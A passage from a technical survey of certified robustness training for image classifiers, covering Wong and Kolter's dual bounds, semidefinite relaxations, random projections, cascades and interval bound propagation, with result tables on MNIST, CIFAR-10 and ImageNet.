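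The free parameter α does not matter here because both ν̂ are positive. In general, Wong and Kolter fix it at u/(u − l), so that an unstable neuron multiplies its ν̂ by the same factor whatever its sign. The dual network is then linear, and one backward pass bounds a margin. The same calculation gives l and u for each layer in turn. Since l, u and J are differentiable functions of the weights, standard training software can minimise the robust loss.

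*Training verified learners with learned verifiers* (2018) instead trains a second network to predict the multipliers from the first network's activations. A poor prediction loosens the bound but does not invalidate it.

### How the bound changes the network

Minimising the robust loss favours networks whose neurons are stable. In the two-ReLU network, suppose training lowers both hidden biases from 0 to −t, with t at most 2ε. The true smallest margin becomes 1 − 2ε + t, while the bound becomes 1 − 3ε + 1.5t. The two are equal at t = 2ε, where both neurons are off throughout the ball and the margin is always 1. As t increases to 2ε, the bound rises 1.5 times as fast as the true smallest margin, so training against the bound pushes these neurons off more strongly than the gain in robustness justifies.

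In the network Wong and Kolter trained on MNIST, an average of more than half of the neurons in the first layer and about 90% of those in the third were off throughout the ball. Few neurons in any layer were unstable. Many filter weights were zero, and some filters consisted entirely of zeros. They attribute this sparsity to the term ε‖ν̂₁‖₁, because penalising absolute values tends to push weights to exactly zero.

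Having few unstable neurons makes the bound both tighter and faster to compute. When Wong and Kolter solved the linear program exactly on this network, the result was very close to J. The difference was much larger on randomly initialised networks and networks with standard training.

### Results on small networks

Their main network has two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 filters, followed by fully connected layers of 100 and 10 units. On MNIST it has 166,406 parameters. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, from 2026, still uses the same layers and parameter count for its certified-trained MNIST model.

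Wong and Kolter used this architecture on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST), and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). For HAR, which contains smartphone sensor readings of human activities, they used a network with one hidden layer of 500 units.

| Dataset and radius | Training | Ordinary error | Error under PGD | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | standard | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
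| MNIST, 0.1 | robust loss | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | standard | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | robust loss | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR, 0.05 | standard | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
| HAR, 0.05 | robust loss | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | standard | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | robust loss | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

For SVHN, their text gives slightly different figures from their table: 34.52% under PGD and 42.09% certified.

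On MNIST, training against the bound brought the typical certified radius up to the training radius of 0.1, while ordinary error rose by less than one percentage point. On Fashion-MNIST, ordinary error more than doubled. Certified error exceeded the error under PGD by only 0.4 to 7 points across the four datasets, so most of the certified error on these networks comes from images that the network misclassifies, either unmodified or under attack.

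However, a network can have a tight bound and still classify poorly. One that gives every input the same answer has a perfectly tight bound. On HAR, Wong and Kolter raised the radius in steps from 0.05 to 1. At every radius, certified error stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the error under a simple one-step attack. But ordinary error rose from 9.2% to 47.7% at radius 0.25, and at radius 1 all three errors were 81.8%, about what guessing among the dataset's six activities would give.

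Training also failed outright from some random starting weights. On MNIST, every run that got stuck at radius 0.1 succeeded when the radius started at 0.05 and increased evenly over the first half of training. Later work on certified training kept this kind of schedule.

Wong and Kolter thought larger networks would help. On Fashion-MNIST they saw no overfitting and suspected the network had too little capacity. They also concluded that SVHN needed a larger model. On HAR, however, adding layers had not helped. Testing larger networks on images required a faster method, since training the small MNIST network already took hours and ImageNet was out of reach.

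Memory was also a problem, especially early in training. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) reports an attempt to compute these certificates for a network at several stages of training with the robust loss. At radius 0.1, the computation needed too much memory before epoch 32, and at 0.2 and 0.3 it was infeasible at every stage. An untrained network probably has more unstable neurons, each of which needs its own vector.

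### A semidefinite bound for one hidden layer

Raghunathan and colleagues developed a different form of certified training at about the same time, for networks with only one hidden layer. They bound how fast the margin can change instead of bounding neurons. In an l-infinity ball of radius ε, the margin can fall by at most ε times the largest l1 norm of its gradient in the ball.

For a network with one hidden layer, the gradient depends on the input only through which neurons are on. Raghunathan and colleagues maximise the gradient's l1 norm over all on-off patterns, including patterns that no input in the ball produces. This problem resembles MAXCUT, an NP-hard problem about dividing a graph in two, and a semidefinite relaxation gives an upper bound on the maximum. Because the bound does not depend on the image, one semidefinite program for each pair of classes, 45 in total for MNIST, covers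 the whole dataset.

Neither the semidefinite bound nor Wong and Kolter's bound is always tighter. In the two-ReLU network, the largest l1 norm of the gradient is 2, which would give the exact radius of 1/2. The semidefinite relaxation raises the 2 to 1 + √2, or about 2.41, so it certifies a radius of 0.41, while Wong and Kolter's bound certifies only 1/3. But lowering both hidden biases by 2ε switches both neurons off in the ball, which raises Wong and Kolter's bound to 1 and leaves the semidefinite bound at 1 − 2.41ε.

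Training uses duality here as well. For each pair of classes, let M be the matrix that Raghunathan and colleagues build from the weights, with D rows. The maximum in the semidefinite program is at most

D·λ⁺(M − diag(c)) + (sum of the positive entries of c)

for any vector c with D entries. Here diag(c) is the matrix with c on its diagonal, and λ⁺ is the largest eigenvalue, or zero if all eigenvalues are negative. Gradient descent adjusts c together with the network's weights, so training needs eigenvectors but no semidefinite solver. With 784 inputs and 500 hidden units, D is 1,285. To save time, each update treats only nine of the 45 pairs.

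On MNIST at radius 0.1, the resulting network had 4.2% ordinary error and 35% certified error. Adding hidden units beyond 500 did not substantially improve accuracy. Wong and Kolter trained a network of the same architecture on their own bound, and Raghunathan and colleagues applied both bounds to both networks.

| Network trained on | Error under PGD | Certified error, semidefinite bound | Certified error, Wong and Kolter's bound |
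|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Both networks withstood most attacks, but each bound was almost useless on the network trained against the other bound. Certified training therefore fits a network to a particular bound, and a low certified error depends on both that fit and the network's robustness. Wong and Kolter also report that their network had the higher ordinary error in this comparison.

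Architecture made the larger difference, because Wong and Kolter's bound works for convolutional networks with several layers. This brought certified error on MNIST down to 5.82%. In *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) later extended the semidefinite approach to ReLU networks of any depth and used it to certify three networks that had been trained without it.

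### Random projections

Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, aimed to train larger networks on the same bound. Most of the computation in J goes into two terms, the l1 norm ‖ν̂₁‖₁ and the sum over unstable neurons. Both involve absolute values, so computing them exactly requires every coefficient separately, for every neuron whose l and u must be found.

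We can estimate an l1 norm using random numbers, without listing the coefficients. For example, a neuron with coefficients 3 and −1 has an l1 norm of 4. If r₁ and r₂ are drawn independently from the standard Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails, then 3r₁ − r₂ also follows a Cauchy distribution, with a spread of |3| + |−1| = 4. The median of its absolute value is 4, so the median absolute result over repeated draws estimates the norm. Normally distributed numbers would give an estimate of the l2 norm instead.

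Sending one random vector through the linear dual network produces one such draw for every neuron in a layer at once. The sum over unstable neurons needs an extra step. Because max(0, ν) = (|ν| + ν)/2 and l is negative,

sum of l·max(0, ν) = ½(−sum of |lν| + sum of lν).

The first sum on the right is another l1 norm, so Cauchy vectors scaled by l can estimate it. A single ordinary vector gives the second sum exactly.

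Wong and colleagues used 50 random vectors in most experiments. In the earlier example of ten weight matrices, each 1,000 by 1,000, this reduces the multiplications needed for the bounds from up to 45 billion to about 3 billion. Doubling the width then multiplies the computation by four, as in a forward pass, instead of by eight. On a single convolutional layer, their exact calculation ran out of GPU memory at about 50,000 hidden units. With 4.2 million hidden units, the estimate took less than a second for ten images.

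The estimates are noisy, with a typical error of about 22% for 50 vectors and 50% for 10, according to the standard formula for the error of a median. An estimate can also fall below the true norm, and the margin bound computed from it may then be too high, so it proves nothing. Wong and colleagues therefore use projections only in training and compute the exact bound on test images, which is easier because testing does not require storing results for gradients.

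They also derive a certificate that holds with high probability, for networks too large for the exact calculation. They use a different estimator, multiply the estimate by a safety factor and take the largest of several repetitions. In their MNIST example, keeping the chance of any failure among the 6,572 estimated norms to at most 1% takes ten repetitions with 200 random vectors each and a safety factor of about 1.28. The exact method needs only 784 vectors for the input coordinates, compared with 2,000 here, so the probabilistic certificate saves work only on larger problems.

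The noise from the projections does little harm to training. On the small MNIST network, certified error at radius 0.1 was 4.48% after training with exact bounds and 4.99% with 50 projections. Training with ten projections gave a similar test error, took less than a minute per epoch and used under 700 MB of memory. The noise also narrowed the gap between training and test error.

The 4.48% improves on the 5.82% that Wong and Kolter reported for the same architecture, also with the exact bound. Wong and colleagues started from a smaller radius, 0.01, raised it over 20 epochs and then repeatedly halved the learning rate. These changes probably account for most of the gain. If so, part of the original certified error came from how the network was trained, not from the bound.

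### Skip connections

The original dual network was derived for networks in which each layer feeds only the next one, but a ResNet block also adds its input x to the output of its layers, giving x + F(x). To handle this, Wong and colleagues define a dual layer for each operation and connect these layers automatically, much as training software assembles gradients.

For a residual block, the method sends the multipliers at the block's output backward along two routes. One copy passes through the dual of F, the other follows the skip connection, and the method adds the results at the block's input. Addition is linear, so its dual is exact, and only the ReLUs inside the block loosen the bound.

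Batch normalisation, which recentres and rescales each neuron's values, also has an exact dual once its mean and scale are fixed. But it moves pre-activation values closer to zero, which makes more neurons unstable. Wong and colleagues found that it could improve convergence while worsening the bound.

### What larger networks gained

They trained three sizes of network. The small one has Wong and Kolter's architecture, the large one has four convolutional layers and two hidden layers of 512 units, and the ResNet has four residual blocks. The sizes below are for CIFAR-10.

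| Network | Hidden units | Parameters | Seconds per epoch, CIFAR-10 | Seconds per epoch, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6,244 | 215,000 | 48 | 74 |
| Large | 62,464 | 2.5 million | 466 | 667 |
| ResNet | 107,496 | 4.2 million | 1,685 | 2,174 |

Time grew roughly in proportion to the number of hidden units from the small network to the large one, as intended. The ResNet took longer than expected for its size, probably because each layer starts its own random vectors, which pass through more layers in a deeper network. At these speeds, the 60 epochs of training on CIFAR-10 take 48 minutes for the small network and 28 hours for the ResNet.

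The next table gives the certified error, with the ordinary error in brackets.

| Dataset and radius | Small | Large | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 4.99% (1.37%) | 3.67% (1.08%) | not reported |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 43.10% (14.87%) | 45.66% (12.61%) | not reported |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.75% (38.91%) | 46.59% (31.28%) | 46.11% (31.72%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 79.25% (72.24%) | 83.43% (80.56%) | 78.22% (71.33%) |

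At the smaller radii, the large network did better than the small one. Its certified error of about 46% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was far below the best earlier figure, which Wong and colleagues give as 80%. The ResNet took more than three times as long as the large network and gained only half a point.

At the larger radii, using a bigger network barely helped or made results worse. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the ResNet took 35 times as long per epoch as the small network and lowered certified error by one percentage point. The large network did worse than the small one even on unperturbed images, misclassifying four out of five. For comparison, Wong and colleagues cite an adversarially trained network that had no robustness certificate and whose error under attack at this radius was 53%.

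A separate test on MNIST at radius 0.1 varied width and depth independently. Making the network eight times as wide lowered certified error from 6.51% to 4.79%, but doubling the width again raised it to 5.27%, which they attribute to overfitting. Increasing the number of convolutional layers from two to six lowered it from 5.28% to 4.20%, so depth alone did not prevent certified training from working at a small radius.

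Wong and colleagues explain the poor results by over-regularisation. A regulariser is a penalty that keeps a network simple, usually by keeping its weights small. In a network with one hidden layer, the robust loss contains the penalty

ε‖W₁D₁W₂‖₁,

where W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two layers and D₁ holds the factors 0, 1 and u/(u − l) for the hidden neurons. The easiest way to reduce it is to shrink weights or switch neurons off. They report that many filters and weights became exactly zero, so that the larger networks did not use their capacity.

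An ordinary regulariser's strength can be adjusted, but here it equals the radius, so reducing it would mean certifying a smaller ball. This fits the table, where using a larger network stopped helping as the radius grew. But the experiments do not isolate the cause. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the large network had a lower ordinary error than the small one but a higher certified error, which suggests looser bounds or weaker robustness more than a lack of usable capacity. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, both errors were higher for the large network, which is consistent with over-regularisation.

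### Cascades

To make up for the unused capacity, Wong and colleagues trained a cascade of networks. They trained the first network on all images, and each later one only on the images that the previous networks could not certify. At test time, the cascade returns the label from the first network that certifies its own prediction, and returns no certificate if none does.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Certified error, single | Certified error, cascade | Ordinary error, single | Ordinary error, cascade |
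|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | small | 4.99% | 3.13% | 1.37% | 3.13% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | small | 43.10% | 33.64% | 14.87% | 33.64% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | large | 45.66% | 41.62% | 12.61% | 35.24% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | ResNet | 46.11% | 36.41% | 31.72% | 35.93% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ResNet | 78.22% | 70.95% | 71.33% | 70.77% |

Certified error fell in every case. On MNIST, the small cascade had lower certified error than the large one at both radii, with 3.13% against 3.42% at 0.1 and 33.64% against 41.62% at 0.3. Ordinary error usually rose, because a cascade loses much of its accuracy on images that the single network classified correctly but could not certify.

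The cascade's certificates can also fail when an attacker chooses its input. In a one-dimensional example with radius 1, the first network answers A for all inputs up to 1.5 and B above that, and the second answers B everywhere. At the input 0, the first network certifies A because it answers A on the whole interval from −1 to 1. If an attacker moves the input to 1, the first network still answers A but can't certify it, because the interval from 0 to 2 includes inputs where it answers B. The cascade then passes the input to the second network, which certifies B, so the cascade's answer changes within the certified radius.

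Each network's certificate remains valid, but it guarantees the cascade's answer only if the same network also classifies the perturbed input. The cascade figures are therefore not proven for the cascade as a whole, and the fair comparison with other certified networks uses the single-network errors: 3.67% on MNIST at 0.1, 46.11% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 78.22% at 8/255.

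## Training against interval bounds: Gowal et al.

Interval bounds take about as much computation as two forward passes, but on an ordinary network they are too loose to certify much. They still became the practical choice for certified training because training can change a network until its intervals are nearly tight.

### DiffAI

The idea goes back to Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*. Their system, DiffAI, uses abstract interpretation, which analyses a program by running it on sets of values instead of single ones. Each layer has a rule, called an abstract transformer, that takes a set containing every possible input to the layer and returns a set containing every possible output. The sets depend differentiably on the weights, so gradient descent can reduce the worst-case loss over the final set.

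The simplest sets are boxes, which give interval bounds. Zonotopes are more precise but take more computation. A zonotope represents each neuron's value as a centre plus a weighted sum of error terms that several neurons can share, so errors can cancel in later layers. According to *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021), DiffAI produced the first certifiably robust network trained on intervals.

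Early results were modest. Gowal and colleagues list a certified error on CIFAR-10 of about 65% for DiffAI's best smaller network and about 76% for its best larger one, at a radius of roughly 2/255. The larger network also had a higher error on unperturbed images, 51.6% compared with 45.8%.

*A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (Mirman, Singh and Vechev, 2019) then extended the system to ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100, which are much deeper than earlier certified networks. Depth alone was not enough to make the networks accurate. The DiffAI-trained ResNet-34 that Müller and colleagues later timed classified little more than a third of its test images correctly.

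### The recipe

Gowal et al. keep the plain intervals, stored as midpoints and half-widths, but change the loss and the training schedule. Like Weng et al., they merge the last linear layer with the margin, so terms common to both class scores cancel.

The training loss uses worst-case scores, which give the true class the lowest score the bounds allow and every rival the highest. Suppose the original image scores 4 for the true class and 1 and 2.2 for two rivals. If the bounds allow the true score to fall to 3 and the rival scores to rise to 2 and 3.5, the cross-entropy loss is 0.19 on the original scores and 1.10 on the worst-case scores. With the last layer merged, the same calculation uses the bounds on the margins directly.

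The full loss is a weighted average of the two:

L = κ·(loss on the original scores) + (1 − κ)·(loss on the worst-case scores).

Training starts with κ = 1, which is ordinary training, and gradually lowers κ to 1/2 or 0, whichever works better. In the example, κ = 1/2 gives a loss of 0.65. Keeping some weight on the original scores helps ordinary accuracy, but the combined loss is then no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

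The radius ε rises from 0 while κ falls, and its final value can exceed the test radius. On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues trained with a final radius 10% larger than the test radius.

| Dataset | Epochs | Batch size | Weight updates | Updates at ε = 0 | Updates while ε rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 100 | 60,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,200 | 1,600 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
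| Downscaled ImageNet | 160 | 1,024 | 200,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Intervals are fast to compute, but the CIFAR-10 runs reported here were very long, at 3,200 epochs, and used 32 tensor processing units, Google's chips for machine learning. A run of 350 epochs with batches of 50 images reached a certified error of 71.70% at 8/255, about three to four percentage points worse than the full schedule.

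### What each part adds

Gowal and colleagues trained every variant ten times on MNIST at radius 0.4 to measure how much each part contributed. They compared their cross-entropy loss with DiffAI's softplus loss, which sums the penalty log(1 + e^(−margin)) over the rival classes. The table gives the median certified error, computed from intervals. The CIFAR-10 versions of the three networks have 8,300, 47,000 and 230,000 hidden units.

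| Loss and last layer | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, separate | 30.09% | 20.24% | 18.32% |
| Softplus, merged | 26.21% | 19.96% | 18.03% |
| Cross-entropy, separate | 25.67% | 18.10% | 16.39% |
| Cross-entropy, merged | 24.94% | 18.02% | 16.33% |

Cross-entropy lowered the error on every network by 1.3 to 4.4 points. Merging the last layer lowered the small network's error by nearly four points with softplus, but hardly helped the others. Gowal and colleagues take this as a sign that larger networks can adjust their weights to make up for a looser bound.

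All these runs raised ε gradually, because training failed when ε was not increased this way. The best network trained without that schedule reached 11.35% accuracy, which is the share of ones in the MNIST test set, so it probably classified every image as a one.

### Results on small images

The small and medium networks in Gowal et al. closely match the small and large networks of Wong and colleagues, though the numbers of hidden units differ somewhat. The large network in Gowal et al. has five convolutional layers, a hidden layer of 512 units and, on CIFAR-10, 17 million parameters.

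Since networks are easiest to certify with the bound they trained on, Gowal and colleagues used an exact mixed-integer solver to compare the methods. They gave it ten minutes per image and tried a linear program if it ran out of time. In the published version, *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, they count an image as vulnerable if both fail. This rule has little effect on the results for small networks. On the small network trained at 0.3 with Wong and colleagues' method, the exact solver ran out of time on only 58 of 10,000 MNIST images.

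PGD would have been a poor substitute for the exact solver. On one image of an eight, 200 PGD steps from each of ten starting points found no attack at radius 0.1, but the solver found an input within that radius that the network classified as a two. This input lay near a corner of the ball of allowed inputs, while gradients over much of the ball pointed in other directions.

The table compares IBP with networks that Gowal and colleagues trained using Wong and colleagues' method. Each entry is for the best network they found with that method at that radius.

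| Dataset and radius | IBP, ordinary error | IBP, error under PGD | IBP, certified error | Wong and colleagues' method, ordinary error | Wong and colleagues' method, certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.06% | 2.11% | 2.23% | 1.08% | 3.01% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 1.66% | 3.90% | 4.48% | 3.22% | 7.27% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% | 13.52% | 26.92% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 1.66% | 10.34% | 14.88% | not reported | not reported |
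| SVHN, 0.01 | 14.82% | 32.46% | 37.60% | 18.10% | 37.96% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 29.84% | 45.09% | 49.98% | 36.01% | 49.96% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.51% | 65.23% | 67.96% | 71.03% | 79.21% |

IBP's advantage grows with the radius. On MNIST, it is less than one percentage point at 0.1 and almost 19 points at 0.3. The best earlier figure at 0.3 was 19.32%, from a network that combined adversarial training with a penalty on unstable neurons. IBP's ordinary error is the same at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 because training at 0.4 gave the best network for all three radii.

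CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is the exception. The two methods tie in the table, but Wong and colleagues had published a certified error of 46.11% with their ResNet, almost four points better than IBP. On networks of similar architecture, IBP's certified error was about 56% for the small network and 55% for the medium one, compared with the published 52.75% and 46.59%. IBP came close only with the large network. At a small radius few neurons are unstable, so linear bounds lose little precision, while intervals still ignore cancellation between neurons.

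At 8/255 the order is reversed even on matching architectures. IBP reached 72.93% on the small network and 72.33% on the medium one, against the published 79.25% and 83.43%. Zhang and colleagues learned from Gowal et al. that the large network's 67.96% came from a run that also included a loss on PGD attacks. Without that loss, certified error was 72.91% with the solvers and 73.52% with intervals.

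Certified training also did worse than adversarial training against actual attacks. At 8/255, 20 PGD steps raised the large IBP network's error to 60.1%. The best adversarially trained network in the comparison had 52.96% error under a similar attack and 12.70% on unperturbed images, though it used a different architecture.

### How training tightens the intervals

A network can become suited to interval bounds by shrinking its weights or switching neurons off. In a linear layer, a neuron's half-width is the sum of its absolute weights, each multiplied by the half-width of the corresponding input. Reducing a weight's absolute value therefore always narrows the interval, and the effect is greatest for weights on inputs with wide intervals. Switching a neuron off throughout the ball is even more effective because its output then has width zero.

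The network with two inputs and two ReLUs shows how strongly the loss favours this. Lowering both hidden biases by t, with t at most 2ε, reduces the largest possible output of each ReLU from 2ε to 2ε − t. The interval bound on the margin rises from 1 − 4ε to 1 − 4ε + 2t, while the true smallest margin rises only from 1 − 2ε to 1 − 2ε + t. The interval bound rises twice as fast as the true smallest margin, and Wong and Kolter's bound rises 1.5 times as fast. At t = 2ε both neurons are off and the interval bound is exact.

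Gowal and colleagues observed this tightening on a toy problem with 13 points in two dimensions and a network with three hidden layers of 100 units. Before training, the interval bounds for one example formed a box far larger than the set of outputs the network could produce. The box shrank towards this set during training.

They also compared interval bounds with the solvers on the trained image classifiers. Both columns give certified error on the same network.

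| Dataset and radius | Intervals | Solvers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% | 0.69 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 4.53% | 4.48% | 0.05 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% | 0.16 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 15.01% | 14.88% | 0.13 |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 39.35% | 37.60% | 1.75 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% | 5.90 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% | 0.48 |

On CIFAR-10, the solvers certified only 48 more images out of 10,000 than interval bounds did at a radius of 8/255, but 590 more at 2/255. A smaller radius makes every interval narrower, so the loss constrains the weights less, and the trained network probably keeps more of the cancellation that interval bounds can't capture. The true differences may be larger where the solvers ran out of time.

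This tightness reduces what the network can learn. The first-layer filters of the IBP networks were mostly zeros, as they were with Wong and Kolter's bound. Gowal and colleagues conclude that IBP strongly limits a network's capacity, so they recommend larger networks. However, intervals can explode in larger networks early in training, which is the main reason for raising ε slowly.

### ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels

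To test the method at scale, Gowal and colleagues trained a WideResNet-10-10 on the 1,000 classes of Downscaled ImageNet. The network has 8 million parameters and almost eight times as many hidden units (1.8 million) as their large CIFAR-10 network. To their knowledge, it was the first ImageNet classifier with a certified error meaningfully below that of random guessing. The radius was 1/255, and they certified the network with intervals alone because a complete solver would have been too slow.

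| Training | Ordinary error | Error under PGD | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.84% | 100.00% | none obtained |
| Adversarial | 51.52% | 70.03% | none obtained |
| IBP | 84.04% | 90.88% | 93.87% |

A classifier that always predicts the same class has a certified error of 99.9% on this dataset, because it is right on one image in a thousand and no perturbation changes its prediction. The IBP network was certifiably correct on 613 of the 10,000 validation images, compared with about 10 for such a classifier. But it classified only 1,596 images correctly without any perturbation, while a network with standard training classified 5,116 correctly.

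Loose bounds explain little of this result. The network still classified 912 images correctly under the PGD attack, so a perfect verifier could have certified at most 299 more than the intervals did. The network misclassified the great majority of the uncertified images even without perturbation. The dataset was hard for this architecture, but with standard training it classified more than three times as many images correctly, so most of the loss in accuracy comes from training on interval bounds.

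Adversarial training gave no certificates, but the resulting network classified 2,997 images correctly under PGD attack, over three times as many as the network trained with IBP. Interval bounds required little enough computation to train and certify a network with 1.8 million hidden units, but that network's 84% error on unperturbed images made it useless in practice.

### Faster and more stable training

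Interval bounds take little compute, but the long training schedules on CIFAR-10 cancelled much of that advantage. Shi and colleagues found two reasons why interval training needed such long schedules. The intervals are extremely wide at the start of training, and training switches off too many neurons.

They measure the first problem by the factor by which the average interval width grows from one layer to the next. For random weights and n inputs per neuron, this factor is n/2 times the average absolute weight. The table lists the factors measured for layers with the same numbers of inputs as those in a seven-layer network. Xavier initialisation draws the weights from a standard range. Gowal and colleagues used orthogonal initialisation, which starts from a matrix whose rows or columns are at right angles to each other.

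| Initialisation | 27 inputs | 576 inputs | 1,152 inputs | 32,768 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier, uniform | 1.30 | 6.00 | 8.48 | 45.25 |
| Orthogonal | 2.09 | 9.58 | 13.54 | 72.22 |
| Shi and colleagues' | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The seven-layer network has the same convolutional and hidden layers as Gowal and colleagues' large one. Multiplying the factors for its six hidden layers gives a total growth factor of about 150,000 with Xavier initialisation and about 2.5 million with orthogonal initialisation. Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes each layer's factor exactly 1 in theory.

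This initialisation keeps the interval width constant but shrinks the ordinary signal. Each layer multiplies the signal's variance by about π/n, where n is the layer's number of inputs, so a layer with 576 inputs shrinks the signal by a factor of about 13.5. The scores of different images then become almost the same, which may slow learning while ε is still small.

Batch normalisation counteracts this shrinkage by rescaling each neuron's values to a standard spread, but it also widens the intervals again. Shi and colleagues tracked the logarithm of the ratio of last-layer width to input width in a network with batch normalisation. In the first epoch, it was 11.56 with their initialisation and 16.29 without it. By the fourth epoch, the values were 11.24 and 11.90, so the initialisation helped mostly in the first few epochs.

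Batch normalisation mainly helps with the second problem. Interval bounds are exact for a neuron that is off throughout the ball, which pushes training towards switching neurons off, and these neurons then pass no gradient back. Batch normalisation moves the centres of the intervals towards zero, so fewer neurons stay on the negative side. Wong and colleagues had worried that this would leave more neurons unstable, but it turned out to be useful with intervals. Shi and colleagues tested the recentring and the rescaling separately on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, keeping the rest of their method fixed.

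| Part of batch normalisation | Neurons always on | Neurons always off | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 90.6% | 69.91% |
| Recentring only | 13.5% | 84.7% | 68.07% |
| Rescaling only | 16.9% | 80.4% | 67.78% |
| Both | 21.3% | 75.9% | 65.58% |

They also add two penalties while ε rises. One applies when a layer's average interval is more than twice as wide as the input's. The other applies when the always-on and always-off neurons contribute very unequally to the mean or variance of a layer's interval centres. Both penalties fade to zero as ε reaches its final value, after which training uses only the interval loss.

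The next table shows the effect of adding these changes to a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Each run lasted 160 epochs, including one epoch at ε = 0 and 80 epochs in which ε increased. The figures are averages over five runs, and the certificates come from interval bounds alone.

| Training | Ordinary error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain IBP | 57.08% | 69.43% |
| With batch normalisation after convolutions only | 57.21% | 69.21% |
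| With batch normalisation after every hidden layer | 53.80% | 67.01% |
| … and the new initialisation | 54.59% | 67.63% |
| … and the penalties, without the new initialisation | 52.45% | 66.34% |
| … and both | 51.72% | 65.58% |

Batch normalisation accounts for 2.4 of the 3.9 points gained, and nearly all of that comes from normalising the fully connected hidden layer, which earlier networks had left unnormalised. The new initialisation helped only when combined with the penalties. Plain IBP came within a point of the 68.44% that Gowal and colleagues obtained with intervals after 3,200 epochs and an extra PGD loss. Part of the earlier difficulty therefore came from training choices rather than from the bound.

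Shi and colleagues reduced training time more than they improved accuracy. They estimate that Gowal and colleagues' schedule takes about 45 GPU-hours on the seven-layer network, while the schedule they propose takes 2.6. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, they reached 82.36% certified error in 80 epochs, compared with an earlier best of 84.14% in 800. On MNIST at 0.4, their average certified error was 11.03%, compared with the 15.01% Gowal and colleagues obtained with interval bounds.

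Linear bounds kept their advantage at the smallest CIFAR-10 radius, 2/255. Shi and colleagues lowered the certified error of interval training there to 47.15%, still above the 46.11% that Wong and colleagues published in 2018. At 8/255, Shi and colleagues' best run certified 34.97% of the test images, but its ordinary error was 51.06%, slightly higher than the 50.51% of Gowal and colleagues' network.

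## Why tighter bounds often train worse, and why size helps little

Networks trained on interval bounds often reach higher certified accuracy than networks trained on tighter linear bounds. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues call this the paradox of certified training in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021). It is a paradox because a tighter relaxation certifies more images on a finished network with standard training. It should also make a better training loss, since it overstates the worst case less and so restricts the weights less. Interval bounds are still at the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

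A theorem by Jovanović and colleagues narrows down the possible causes. Suppose relaxation A always gives tighter bounds than relaxation B. With the weights that maximise certified accuracy under B, A certifies every image that B does, so the best certified accuracy under A is at least as high. If A does worse in practice, the likely reason is that gradient descent finds worse weights, although the theorem doesn't account for differences between training and test images.

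### Five relaxations on the same networks

Jovanović and colleagues trained the same networks with five relaxations. Four were intervals, DeepZ (which uses parallel lines), CROWN (which adapts its lower slopes), and CROWN-IBP (which uses CROWN's lines only for the margins). The fifth, hBox, keeps exact linear expressions for stable neurons but replaces the output of each unstable neuron with an interval.

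They measured tightness on a convolutional MNIST network with standard training by certifying test images at 100 radii between 0 and 0.07 and computing the area under the resulting curve. The other columns give certified accuracy when the same relaxation is used for training and certification, at a radius of 0.3 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 on SVHN and CIFAR-10.

| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, conv. | Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | Fashion-MNIST, conv. | SVHN, conv. | CIFAR-10, conv. |
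|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 74.0% | 86.8% | 40.4% | 52.0% | 28.9% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 57.0% | 83.7% | 39.6% | 47.1% | 23.6% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 70.5% | 75.4% | 41.1% | 40.0% | 27.5% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 64.2% | 69.8% | 35.0% | 34.0% | 24.5% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 57.3% | 70.2% | 30.2% | 31.5% | 23.4% | out of memory |

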